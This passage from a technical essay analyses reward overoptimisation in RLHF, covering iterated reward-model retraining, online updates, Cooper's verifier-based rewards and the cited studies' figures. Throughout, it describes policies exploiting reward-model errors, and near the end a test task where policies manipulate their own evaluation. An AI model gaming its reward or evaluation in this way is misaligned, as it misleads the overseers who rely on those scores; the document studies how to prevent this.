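A policy can also overfit the prompts it trains on, even when the reward is nearly perfect. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) trained Google's PaLM 2 models on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check. Their method, ReST-EM, samples many solutions, keeps the correct ones, fine-tunes on them and repeats. Gains diminished after a couple of rounds, even though there was no learned reward model to exploit. Singh and colleagues suggest that the models were overfitting the 7,500 mathematics problems and 2,342 coding problems used for training.

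Selection on a right-or-wrong score does not compound over rounds as selection on a ranking does. If a policy solves a problem 20% of the time, one round with perfect learning leaves only its correct solutions, at a KL divergence of $\log 5$, or 1.6 nats, from the original policy. The next round has no incorrect solutions left to remove. In practice, later rounds can help because learning is imperfect and because the improved policy solves some problems for the first time. But the supply of new correct solutions shrinks, and the policy trains more and more on problems it can already solve.

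To limit this overfitting, Singh and colleagues fine-tune the original base model in every round, using samples from the latest policy. ReST instead continues from the previous round's model. Restarting from the base model gave similar results on the training tasks and much better results on related tasks. Automatic checks can also fail, because a wrong argument can reach the right answer. In preliminary tests, Singh and colleagues found many more of these flawed solutions when they showed the model the correct answer and asked for the reasoning.

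Overfitting to prompts is easy to detect, because the reward on new prompts falls behind the reward on training prompts. Dong and colleagues saw this gap when they sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model favour its most likely words. Exploiting the reward model's errors doesn't produce this gap, because the reward model overrates the same flaws on new prompts.

Loss of variety also undermines the method, because a reward model can't select between 32 nearly identical responses. Ideal selection always narrows the spread of scores. If scores are normally distributed, one round of best-of-4 reduces their standard deviation to 70% of its original value, and a second round reduces it to 54%. But the variety of wording depends a good deal on how developers sample, as the RAFT results show.

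| Training | SFT policy's best-of-$K$ reward | Reward after training | Distinct word pairs, as a share of all pairs | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT policy) | – | 0.77 | 0.250 | 145 |
| $K = 8$, temperature 0.7 | 3.41 | 2.20 | 0.230 | 161 |
| $K = 8$, temperature 0.85 | 2.91 | 2.18 | 0.237 | 158 |
| $K = 8$, temperature 1.0 | 2.48 | 2.14 | 0.263 | 146 |
| $K = 32$, temperature 1.0 | 3.43 | 2.29 | 0.258 | 156 |

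Training made the policy's wording less varied at the lowest temperature and slightly more varied at a temperature of 1.0. The higher temperature lowered the reward only slightly, and a larger $K$ more than offset the loss.

The table also shows possible length bias. In the preference data, preferred responses averaged 154 in length and rejected ones 144. The policy trained at the lowest temperature reached 161, longer than either. But optimising this reward model doesn't necessarily produce length bias, since PPO reached a reward of 2.08 with an average length of 128.

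A frozen reward model also has no influence over skills that its prompts don't test. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the reward rose over the ten rounds while translation and reading comprehension steadily got worse. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. This forgetting, often called the *alignment tax*, would happen even if every reward were correct.

### Remedies that leave the reward model frozen

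A KL penalty to the original policy can in theory stop the compounding completely. Dong and colleagues rank responses by a penalised reward,

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_0$ the original one. Once $\pi$ reaches the optimum of the standard objective, this quantity is the same for every response. (In the first section's example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, it is 1.03 for all three.) The best of $n$ is then a random choice, and further rounds change nothing.

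In the RAFT experiments, raising the penalty coefficient from 0 to 0.1 kept the policy closer to its starting point and lowered the final reward from 2.14 to 2.03. Fluency and variety hardly changed. The reward comes from the proxy model being optimised, so it doesn't measure whether the penalty protects true quality. Gao and colleagues measured true quality in their PPO runs using a gold score. At a given distance from the starting policy, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably raise the gold score. They conclude that the penalty works like early stopping, but warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

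Once developers know where true quality peaks, they can simply stop there, which in the example with the flaw means after three rounds. Finding the peak requires some measure of true quality, because the proxy reward doesn't show when the peak has passed, even on new prompts. If quality has only one peak, a few well-chosen checkpoints are enough. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, uses responses with both proxy and true scores to find the best $n$, and it recovered the peak in their experiments. In Lin and colleagues' runs, stopping early reduced the alignment tax by preserving other skills, but it also lowered the reward. Averaging the model's weights from before and after training gave a better trade-off than almost all the other methods they tried, and in separate PPO runs it was much more effective than a KL penalty.

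A length penalty removes one known error from the score but leaves the others. The best measurements come from DPO, where Rafailov and colleagues found that a length correction did not prevent the decline described earlier and may have made it worse. When one easy way to raise the score is gone, training may rely more on another.

To reduce the effect of errors they haven't identified, developers can train an ensemble of reward models and use the average score, or a more cautious one such as the minimum. In the example with normal errors, averaging four models with independent errors would make 80% of the proxy gain real instead of 50%. If the models share half of their error variance, the figure falls to 62%, and they may well share more when they are trained on the same comparisons and start from the same language model. An error that all the models make will remain however their scores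 are combined. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles also need a lot of computing power, and Lin and colleagues did not have enough to load several reward models at once.

Label smoothing is applied earlier, while the reward model is still being trained. In each epoch of Zhu and colleagues' method, the model is updated using the labels, and then the labels are moved toward the model's predictions. If two responses are compared many times in the data, the model quickly learns the true preference rate, and smoothing changes little. With only one comparison, the model's prediction is still close to 50% when the label begins to soften, so the reward never becomes extreme. The method recovers the true rewards in the example with three responses, and it also improved reward training in tests with neural networks. It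 makes the reward model less confident about responses with few comparisons, but it doesn't identify which of them are good.

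## What changes when the reward model is retrained between rounds?

In each round of iterated RLHF, developers sample responses from the latest policy, collect new comparisons between them, retrain the reward model and optimise the policy against it. The comparisons provide new evidence about which responses people prefer, whereas a length penalty, an ensemble or early stopping can only limit the damage from a frozen reward model. The reward model is still frozen while the policy trains, so the policy can overoptimise within a round, but retraining limits how long the errors of any one reward model can compound.

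### How new labels expose errors

In the previous section's example, one response in a thousand has a flaw, and the reward model scores flawed responses above all others. A pair gives evidence about the flaw only if exactly one of its responses has it. If a fraction $p$ of the policy's responses are flawed, a fraction $2p(1-p)$ of pairs meet this condition, or about two in 1,000 pairs from the original policy.

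Selection makes overrated responses more common, so labellers are more likely to see them. Two ideal rounds of best-of-4 raise the share of flawed responses to 1.6%, and 1,000 pairs from that policy include about 31 informative pairs. Getting as many from the original policy would take more than 15,000 pairs. The flaw has barely lowered average quality at this point, so retraining the reward model can correct the error before it does much harm.

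This works only while the policy still gives some responses without the flaw. Once 99% of responses have it, informative pairs are as rare as when 1% did. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes such a case, in which the preference data contained a bias strongly correlated with response quality. In each round, the researchers sampled four responses to each of 2,560 new prompts from the best policy so far. GPT-4.1 ranked them, and the researchers added the rankings to the old data, trained a new reward model and restarted reinforcement learning from the initial model. Nearly all of the best policy's responses were biased, so most new pairs had the bias on both sides. These pairs diluted the older ones in which only the preferred response was biased, so the bias weakened over the rounds, but response quality also fell.

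### How errors add up over the rounds

Suppose each round continues from the last policy and measures the KL penalty from it. The optimum in round $k$ is then the previous policy reweighted by the exponential of the new reward, $\pi_k \propto \pi_{k-1}\exp(r_k/\beta)$. Taking logarithms and substituting back to the first round gives

$$\log \pi_k(y \mid x) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i(x,y) - c_k(x)$$

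where $c_k(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The policy has accumulated the rewards from every round. If each reward model's score is the true reward $r^*$ plus an error $\varepsilon_i$, the sum is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i = k\,r^* + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \varepsilon_i$$

A frozen reward model makes the same error $\varepsilon$ in every round, so after $k$ rounds the total error is $k\varepsilon$, growing as fast as the true reward's contribution. If each round's reward model makes an independent error with standard deviation $s$, some of the errors cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{k}$. After 16 rounds, the true reward has been added 16 times, while the typical total error is $4s$ instead of the $16s$ from a frozen model.

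Real errors are unlikely to be independent. The reward models usually start from the same pretrained model, the labellers may share the same habits, and pooled datasets overlap. If the errors in any two rounds have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of their sum is

$$s\sqrt{k + k(k-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, this comes to $11.7s$ after 16 rounds, much closer to the frozen model's $16s$ than to the $4s$ for independent errors. Relative to the true reward, the error does not fall below $s\sqrt{\rho}$, or $0.71s$, however many rounds there are. *StaQ* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning in general, notes that successive value estimates often reuse the same network and overlapping data, so it is unclear how much their errors cancel in methods that rely on such averaging.

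Besides the benefit of averaging, new labels can remove an error in the reward model. Suppose response B is truly 1 point worse than response A, but the first reward model overrates B by 2 points and so scores it 1 point better. With $\beta = 1$, four rounds against that model multiply the odds of B over A by about 55. If retraining removes the error after the first round, the log-odds rise by 1 and then fall by 1 in each of the next three rounds, which leaves the odds at about a seventh of their original value. A larger error takes longer to undo. If the first model overrates B by 5 points, the first round raises the log-odds by 4, and it takes four accurate rounds to return them to where they began.

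Restarting from the SFT policy avoids this problem because the policy then depends only on the latest reward model. This removes the earlier models' errors, but it also removes the averaging across rounds. Pooling the labels can restore the averaging, since a reward model trained on every round's labels averages their noise. To compare the options, suppose two responses differ by 1 point in true reward, and each round's labels estimate that gap with an independent error of standard deviation 1. The table shows the error in the final policy's log-odds after four rounds, as a fraction of the true reward's contribution.

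| Reward model | Restarting from the SFT policy | Continuing from the latest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen after the first round | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Retrained on the latest labels only | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Retrained on all labels pooled | 0.50 | 0.61 |

Pooling labels while continuing is slightly worse than using only the latest labels, because the first round's labels influence all four reward models, so their noise counts more heavily. The table covers only random label noise. It leaves out errors that every reward model shares and the advantage of labelling the current policy's responses.

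Gao and colleagues analysed the loop differently, by applying their formula for reinforcement learning to each round. They assumed that the coefficients $a$ and $b$ are the same for every new reward model, and that distances, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, add up across rounds. If $k$ equal rounds cover a total distance $d$, the final gold score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

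At a given distance, retraining therefore adds $b\,d\log k$. The second round adds $0.69\,bd$ and the fourth only $0.29\,bd$. Retraining doesn't change $a$, so it doesn't reduce regressional Goodhart, the shortfall that comes from selecting on a noisy score. Under the formula, the peak is also $k$ times as far away and $k$ times as high, which can't continue indefinitely. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to hold only up to some number of rounds, because the underlying curve should stop holding over very short distances.

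### From Atari games to weekly updates

Evidence that early labels become outdated predates the method's use on large language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the better one. A reward model learned from these choices while the agent trained on the model's scores.

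In one experiment, the researchers collected labels only at the beginning of training, using simulated choices based on the true reward. The agents often did poorly because the reward model had learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and they repeated the same volley indefinitely. An early agent rarely wins a point, so clips of its play probably contain little evidence that winning points is good.

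In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In the offline runs, people labelled only responses from the original model. In the online runs, people also labelled responses from the current policy as it trained, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during training. Each time, they started again from the original language model and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. They gathered three quarters of the labels collected during training in its first half. Labellers then compared the final policies.

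| Task | Labels for each policy | Preference for the online policy |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a story happily | 5,000 | 50% |
| Continue a story descriptively | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summarise Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summarise news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

(The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts, but its detailed results give 64%.) Fresh labels made no clear difference on the two style tasks. Ziegler and colleagues suggest these tasks need very little data. They also held the policies to a KL divergence of 6 or 10 nats from the original model, which would limit how far the responses could move from those the reward model was trained on.

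Online training's advantage on summaries is less certain than it looks, because training runs varied considerably and repeating each one with human labels was too expensive. On Reddit posts, the policy trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. That difference is nearly as large as the one between online and offline training, and it is implausible that doubling the labels made the policy worse.

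Retraining also can't correct flaws in the labellers' judgements. The online summary policies copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84% on news. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that many labellers judged accuracy quickly by checking whether a summary copied the text. More labels of this kind would only have taught the reward model to favour copying more reliably.

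Continuous labelling made such problems harder to catch, because a poor labeller's choices could reach the reward model before anyone noticed. A bug in any part could also stop the whole system. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended collecting labels in batches, freezing the reward model while the policy trains and then labelling the new policy's outputs for the next batch. They expected this loop, described at the start of this section, to leave more time for quality control.

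Anthropic carried out a similar plan with models of up to 52 billion parameters. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) first tested how far they could trust a fixed reward model. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised the policy against one of them. The two reward models gave the policy similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other. The researchers note that this test can miss errors that both models make.

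"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" attributes the reward model's unreliability at high scores to a lack of comparisons between high-scoring responses. To collect more, the researchers had crowdworkers chat with their best policies and compare the responses. They mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and trained new reward models and policies, repeating the process roughly once a week for about five weeks. Because reinforcement learning tends to make responses less varied, they deployed several policies at once, taken from different points in training and different rounds.

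The helpfulness data came from three sources: 44,000 comparisons from a model without preference training, 52,000 from best-of-$n$ sampling (usually with $n = 16$), and 22,000 from the weekly policies. The final reward model, trained on all three, correctly ranked 74%, 70% and 67% of held-out pairs from these sources, respectively. Its scores for the responses rose from each source to the next, so better responses were harder to rank even when the model had trained on data from the same source.

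Crowdworkers clearly preferred the weekly policies to those trained without the new data. But the weekly policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. One 52B policy used the 44,000 original comparisons, and another used a mixture of the same size, with about 15,000 comparisons from each source. The training settings were identical, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

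This is good evidence that the coverage of the comparisons matters as well as their number. However, it does not isolate the effect of weekly retraining. A third of the mixture came from best-of-$n$ sampling, the two policies trained on partly different prompts, and Bai and colleagues think the crowdworkers probably improved during the project. Even for the weekly policies, human ratings did not match the gains the reward models predicted.

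New comparisons also have to include examples of good responses. To collect data on harmful requests, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and choose the more harmful response at each turn. This kept the conversation on a harmful path, so the data contained few examples of sophisticated responses to harmful requests. Some early policies learned to give the same exaggerated answer to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues suggest asking crowdworkers to choose the best response instead. The weekly collection included no new data on harmful requests.

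### Five versions of Llama 2

Meta used the loop on a much larger scale, collecting more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two different versions of the model, sampled at different temperatures for variety. Before training each new version of the chat model, Meta collected comparisons using responses from the latest version, because the reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on responses unlike those it has trained on.

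Touvron and colleagues trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and set aside 1,000 comparisons from every batch for testing. The final helpfulness model ranked 63% of pairs correctly across all the helpfulness tests. Its accuracy was 81% when annotators had marked one response as significantly better, but only 55% when they saw little or no difference. Reward model accuracy was still rising as weekly batches accumulated, and larger models were more accurate with the same amount of data.

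Meta trained five versions of the policy, called RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Until the fourth, Meta used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning, sampling responses from the latest 70B model and choosing among them with the best reward model available at the time. Meta trained the smaller models on these chosen responses instead of their own. After the fourth version, Meta ran rejection sampling and then PPO on the resulting model.

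Through RLHF-V3, Meta trained each version only on the best samples from the model before it. The models kept improving overall but lost some skills, and RLHF-V3 was worse than its predecessors at writing poems that rhyme. Each version started again from the base model, so a skill that was rare in the latest samples probably got little reinforcement. Retraining the reward model couldn't have prevented the loss, because a reward model can choose only among the responses it is given. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions, which fixed the problem and improved performance considerably, although the paper gives no figures.

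The best sampling temperature changed too. After RLHF, it was between 1.2 and 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 responses. Touvron and colleagues recommend adjusting the temperature as training progresses, since a setting that suits one version of the model may produce too little variety in the next version's responses.

To check for overoptimisation, they also scored the policies with a more general reward model, trained on public preference datasets. They found no sign of its scores diverging from those of their own reward models, and they suggest that the repeated updates may have helped. That suggestion remains a guess, because they didn't train a policy against a frozen reward model. Their own reward models had also trained on public preference data, so the general model may well have shared some of their errors.

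The final model's advantage over ChatGPT was larger when judged by Meta's reward models than by GPT-4, though its win rate was still above 60% with GPT-4. In a separate human evaluation, the 70B model won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. The prompts were different, and the GPT-4 figure excludes ties, but mild overoptimisation would produce this pattern.

### A controlled test over four rounds

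Wolf and colleagues measured overoptimisation directly by simulating the whole loop, with a 410M policy and a 7B gold model as the labeller. Most runs used 70M reward models and some used 160M ones. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. Each new reward model started from the same checkpoint and trained for five epochs. The policy then trained for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty of 0.0001. Every 300 steps, the researchers used both the proxy and gold models to score its responses to 2,000 unseen instructions.

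The experiments ran for four rounds and varied the labels used, the way reward models were combined and the starting point of each policy. Each setting had eight random seeds, except restarting from the SFT policy with only the latest labels and reward model, which had four.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once the policy's KL divergence from the SFT policy exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the SFT policy kept positive gold scores even at large KL divergences. This was true whether the reward model trained on all the labels so far, an equal-sized sample from every round, or only the latest 1,000 labels.

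In the runs with only the latest labels, the final reward model had as many comparisons as the first one. The main difference was that the responses came from a more recent policy. The collapse disappeared anyway, so labelling newer responses must help even without more data. The comparison by Bai and colleagues, which used real people and a much larger model, also suggests this.

Pooling all the labels also helped. It gave the best gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and was already ahead in the second round. Sampling equally from every round, with the total held constant, was only slightly better than using the latest labels alone. So pooling seems to help mainly because it provides more labels, and less because it mixes labels from different rounds. Reward models trained on very few comparisons gain the most from extra ones, and even the fourth reward model had at most 4,000.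 However, pooling makes reward model training take longer every round.

Keeping the old reward models and combining them with the new one might use earlier rounds with less compute. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights. With 70M-parameter reward models, these methods did about as well as using the latest model alone, and none matched pooling. With 160M-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest helped much more and came close to pooling by the fourth round. But both require running every reward model during policy training, so the compute they need also grows with each round.

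The policy's starting point mattered most when an earlier round had gone wrong. Restarting from the SFT policy was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the latest policy began each round far from the SFT policy. On average, they overoptimised again in the second round, and their mean gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the SFT policy and used the same scheme for sampling labels improved every round.

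This seems to contradict the calculation above, in which continuing averages out the noise in the reward models, but that calculation assumes that every round reaches its exact optimum. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety, which leaves PPO with few alternatives to explore. A damaged policy may also produce pairs in which both responses are bad in the same way, which gives the next reward model little evidence about how to recover.

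They also tried starting each round from weights partway between those of the previous round's starting and final policies. Performance improved steadily on average, and the method worked better with the larger reward model, but it couldn't recover the runs that had overoptimised most. It also did worse than restarting from the SFT policy, although Wolf and colleagues think it might catch up with more rounds. Restarting is limited too, because each policy has to relearn what the previous one had learned, within the same number of steps.

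### Why the gains level off

Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every setting. With pooled labels, each round adds a smaller proportion of new data, since the second round doubles the dataset while the fourth enlarges it by a third. Aouad and colleagues' upper limit on improvement suggests how quickly this could reduce the gains. If 1% of responses are relevant to any given prompt, the limit is 2.47 standard deviations with 1,000 comparisons, 2.73 with 2,000, 2.87 with 3,000 and 2.96 with 4,000. If each round adds 1,000 comparisons, the fourth raises the limit by less than half as much as the second.

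However, that limit assumes that every labelled response comes from the original policy. An improved policy can produce responses that the original would almost never give, so labelling those responses may raise the limit much faster. The fixed number of PPO steps may also explain part of the levelling off, or the proxy and gold scores may already have been so close that better labels could correct less.

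Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, after putting both on the same scale, because averages can hide remaining errors among the highest-scoring responses. With pooled labels, the distributions became more alike as the policy's responses became more like those in the training data, then diverged again as the responses became less like them. This happened in every round, most sharply in the first. A new reward model therefore extends the range over which a policy can train safely, but the policy can still leave that range before the next labels arrive.

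Ideally, the loop would settle on a reward model that stays the same when retrained on responses from a policy optimised against it. Wolf and colleagues draw on a theorem about predictions that influence the data they are later tested on. It guarantees steady convergence to a stable model if, among other conditions, a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. RLHF generally fails this condition because a small change in reward can greatly change the best policy, so more rounds are not guaranteed to bring the loop closer to a stable reward model.

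It is unclear how much of this carries over to large models. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly affected where a single round peaked, so the small policy is less of a concern. The small reward models are a bigger concern, because merging them went from nearly useless to competitive with pooling when their size roughly doubled. The levelling off may also come much later with more data, as Llama 2's reward models were still improving after far more than 4,000 comparisons. The weak KL penalty also let policies move so far that many overoptimised badly, so continuing from the latest policy might work well for a developer who stopped each round early.

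Simulated labels also leave out changes in labelling standards. The gold model applies the same standard in every round, so old and new labels never conflict and can be pooled safely, whereas people may change their standards as they gain experience or receive new instructions. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes repeated training of a conversational model in production, gives some reason for optimism. Each retrained reward model improved on the newest batch of labels, while its performance on older batches stayed steady or rose slightly. The paper attributes this to keeping the annotation guidelines nearly the same throughout. If the guidelines had changed substantially, training on the old labels could have given the new reward model preferences that the developers no longer wanted.

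## Can the reward model be updated throughout training?

Wolf and colleagues found that a policy can overoptimise before the next labels arrive, even when developers retrain the reward model between rounds. Updating the reward model more often leaves the policy less time to overoptimise. Some methods update it after every batch, and others at a few points during a single training run. How much this can help depends on the information used in each update. New preference labels or automatic checks can show that a particular score is wrong. Without them, a method can only reuse the old labels or train the reward model on its own scores.

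### New labels in every batch

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared four algorithms on the same 200,000 prompts, with one simulated choice per prompt and 64 prompts per batch:

- *Offline RLHF* is ordinary single-round RLHF, with all the choices made between responses from the SFT policy.
- *Periodic RLHF* is the iterated loop of the previous section, with pooled labels, a restart from the SFT policy in each round and a new round every 400 batches (25,600 choices).
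- *Online RLHF* makes a small update to the reward model and then to the policy after every batch, without ever starting over.
- *Information-directed exploration* adds to online RLHF a way of choosing which responses to compare.

Periodic RLHF works better with shorter periods, but the amount of data processed rises quickly because each round reprocesses the batches from earlier rounds. Seven rounds of 400 batches collect 2,800 batches but process 11,200 in total. Halving the period to 200 batches raises that total to 21,000.

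In the online version, the reward model takes one step on the Bradley-Terry loss for each batch. The policy update for a response $y$, paired with another response $y'$, is

$$\Delta\theta = \Big(p_\phi(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\Big)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \beta\,\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

Here $p_\phi$ is the reward model's predicted chance that $y$ beats $y'$, and $\bar\pi$ is a policy whose weights are a moving average of recent policy weights. The full method sums the KL term over the tokens of the response. Every pair appears in both orders. If $p_\phi$ is 0.73 and $\epsilon$ is zero, the update raises the log-probability of $y$ and lowers that of $y'$, each with a strength of 0.23.

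Asghari and colleagues call the small positive number $\epsilon$ an *affirmative nudge*. Without it, online training improved the policy for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier checkpoint avoided the collapse, but both gave worse policies than adding the nudge. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the strengths in the example become +0.28 and −0.18, so training reinforces the winner more strongly than it discourages the loser.

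The nudge probably works because the update otherwise only separates two responses, and the DPO experiments showed that both can become less likely as the gap widens. For ordinary samples from the policy, a constant nudge would cancel out on average, because the probabilities must sum to one. But these responses contain only tokens that were among the five most likely at each step, so nudging them upwards moves probability away from the less likely tokens that the sampler never uses.

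For each prompt in a batch, the online algorithm samples 16 responses and has the simulator compare two chosen at random. After updating the reward model, it trains the policy on that pair and on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16. It then trains on another 64 prompts that have no new labels, using the two best and two worst responses to each. The reward model thus lets a label on one pair affect training on many other responses. This may be why updating the policy directly on the choices, without a reward model, fell well short of online RLHF, although the best version Asghari and colleagues found improved somewhat on offline RLHF.

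Information-directed exploration replaces the random pair with the one whose label should be most informative for the reward model. The researchers attached 100 small networks to the reward model, which enlarged it by less than 5%. Each network combines a fixed random part with a trained part, so their predictions for a response differ until training on labels brings them closer. From the 120 possible pairs of 16 responses, the algorithm picks the pair with the highest variance in the networks' predictions of which response will be preferred. The variance is zero if every network gives one response a 50% chance, because the predictions are identical, and 0.16 if half the networks predict 90% and half predict 10%. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral".

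With fewer than 20,000 choices, information-directed exploration matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000, a gain of more than tenfold. The widely quotable figure of 1,000 is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rate after $n$ choices with

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

and extended the curves until one million choices with exploration matched one billion with offline RLHF. That takes the offline curve 5,000 times beyond its data. The result also depends heavily on the exponents. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million, $b$ has to be about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline RLHF. If it were 1.8 times as large, the gain would be about 230.

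Even the tenfold gain doesn't come only from updating the reward model. The algorithms were compared at equal numbers of labels but not equal compute. For every 64 labels, the online algorithms generate 2,048 responses, compared with about 256 for offline RLHF. Offline RLHF also trains on random pairs of responses instead of the best and worst of 16, and its update has no nudge. Giving it the same pairs and nudge would show how much the new labels contribute.

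New labels on current responses can correct any error that the labeller notices, but not the labeller's own mistakes, which a simulation like this one can't reveal. With human labellers, each small update would also have to wait for their choices, leaving little time for the quality control that Ziegler and colleagues wanted.

### Automatically checked answers

For some tasks, a program can provide the new information. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with known answers. A rule-based checker called Math-Verify extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with the known one. It rarely accepts a wrong answer but often rejects a right one in an unexpected format. On a test set with 549 correct and 549 incorrect responses, it accepted 345 of the correct ones and 15 of the incorrect ones, so 96% of the responses it accepted were correct,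 but it missed 37% of the correct responses.

A reward model can handle more formats. Hong and colleagues trained one with 1.5 billion parameters to read the problem, the known answer and a response, and to predict whether the response is correct. Its training set contained 58,700 responses on which Math-Verify and a language model agreed. It reached 89% accuracy on the test set, while Math-Verify reached 80%. But a policy can learn to exploit a reward model's errors, so Cooper keeps updating the model during training. Each step works as follows:

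1. The policy writes 16 responses to each problem, and the reward model scores them.
2. The policy trains on the scores with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each score with the average for the same problem.
3. For the reward model's update, Cooper picks a random response that Math-Verify accepts as the positive example.
4. An assistant language model rewrites that response so that it reaches a wrong answer. If Math-Verify rejects the result, it becomes the negative example; otherwise the assistant tries again.
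5. The reward model trains on the pair with the Bradley-Terry loss. Problems without a valid pair are skipped.

Cooper doesn't use the policy's own rejected responses as negative examples because too many of them are correct (204 of 738, or 28%, in the test set). It rewrites correct responses instead. Each resulting pair has nearly the same style but different final answers, so the reward model has to learn to check the answer.

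Hong and colleagues trained two small models on 10,000 problems and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The table shows their average accuracy.

| Reward during training | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(These averages come from the paper's individual test scores. The paper itself gives 38.9% for Qwen with the frozen reward model, which doesn't match those scores.)

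With the frozen reward model, both policies ended up far worse than they started. Qwen's reward on training responses jumped to nearly 1 around step 120, while its accuracy on new problems collapsed. Cooper's rewards stayed near 0.5. The test accuracy of its reward model stayed within half a point of 89.7%, so the constant updates didn't make the reward model unstable.

This is good evidence that updating the reward model can prevent a collapse. The case for using a reward model at all is weaker, because training directly on Math-Verify's verdicts scored only 0.5 points lower than Cooper and took less compute. The comparison between Cooper and the frozen reward model is also unequal, because the frozen model received no new verdicts during training.

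The updates can train the reward model not to treat a familiar style as proof that an answer is correct. They give it no direct evidence about a strange response that it wrongly scores highly, since such a response would not appear among the negative examples. They also can't train it to penalise bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, because Math-Verify marks that answer correct. Open-ended writing usually has no comparable checker.

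A reward model can also be updated using existing human feedback. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a language model to write critiques of responses and a second model to score those critiques. At every iteration, the scoring model first trains on current critiques of the examples that have human feedback, then scores critiques of the other examples. It can therefore adapt as the critiques change, without new human feedback.

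Human demonstrations can also inform the reward. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines automatic checks with a *discriminator*, a model that learns to distinguish human demonstrations from the policy's outputs. The policy gets a higher reward for outputs that look like demonstrations. In the test task, a policy could manipulate its own evaluation, and 10% of the demonstrations showed this manipulation. The method still came close to the accuracy of training on the true reward, with very little cheating.

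The paper suggests that the discriminator starts to penalise cheating once it becomes common. Suppose an ideal discriminator sees equal numbers of demonstrations and policy outputs, and 10% of the demonstrations contain cheating. If the policy also cheats 10% of the time, a cheating example is equally likely to come from either source. If the policy cheats 50% of the time, the chance that a cheating example is a demonstration falls to 17%. The discriminator therefore provides little pressure against a flaw that is as common in the demonstrations as in the outputs, and the paper warns that the method won't always prevent reward hacking.

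### Reweighting the old labels

Retraining the reward model can help even without new labels, because a model that can't fit every response well fits the common ones best. Suppose quality rises with length up to 200 words and then falls, but the reward model can learn only a straight line. If most SFT responses have about 150 words, the best-fitting line slopes upwards. Once the policy writes about 250 words, the best-fitting line for its responses slopes downwards. Some of the old pairs already show that quality falls after 200 words, because the SFT policy occasionally writes long responses, but there are too few of these pairs to change the slope.

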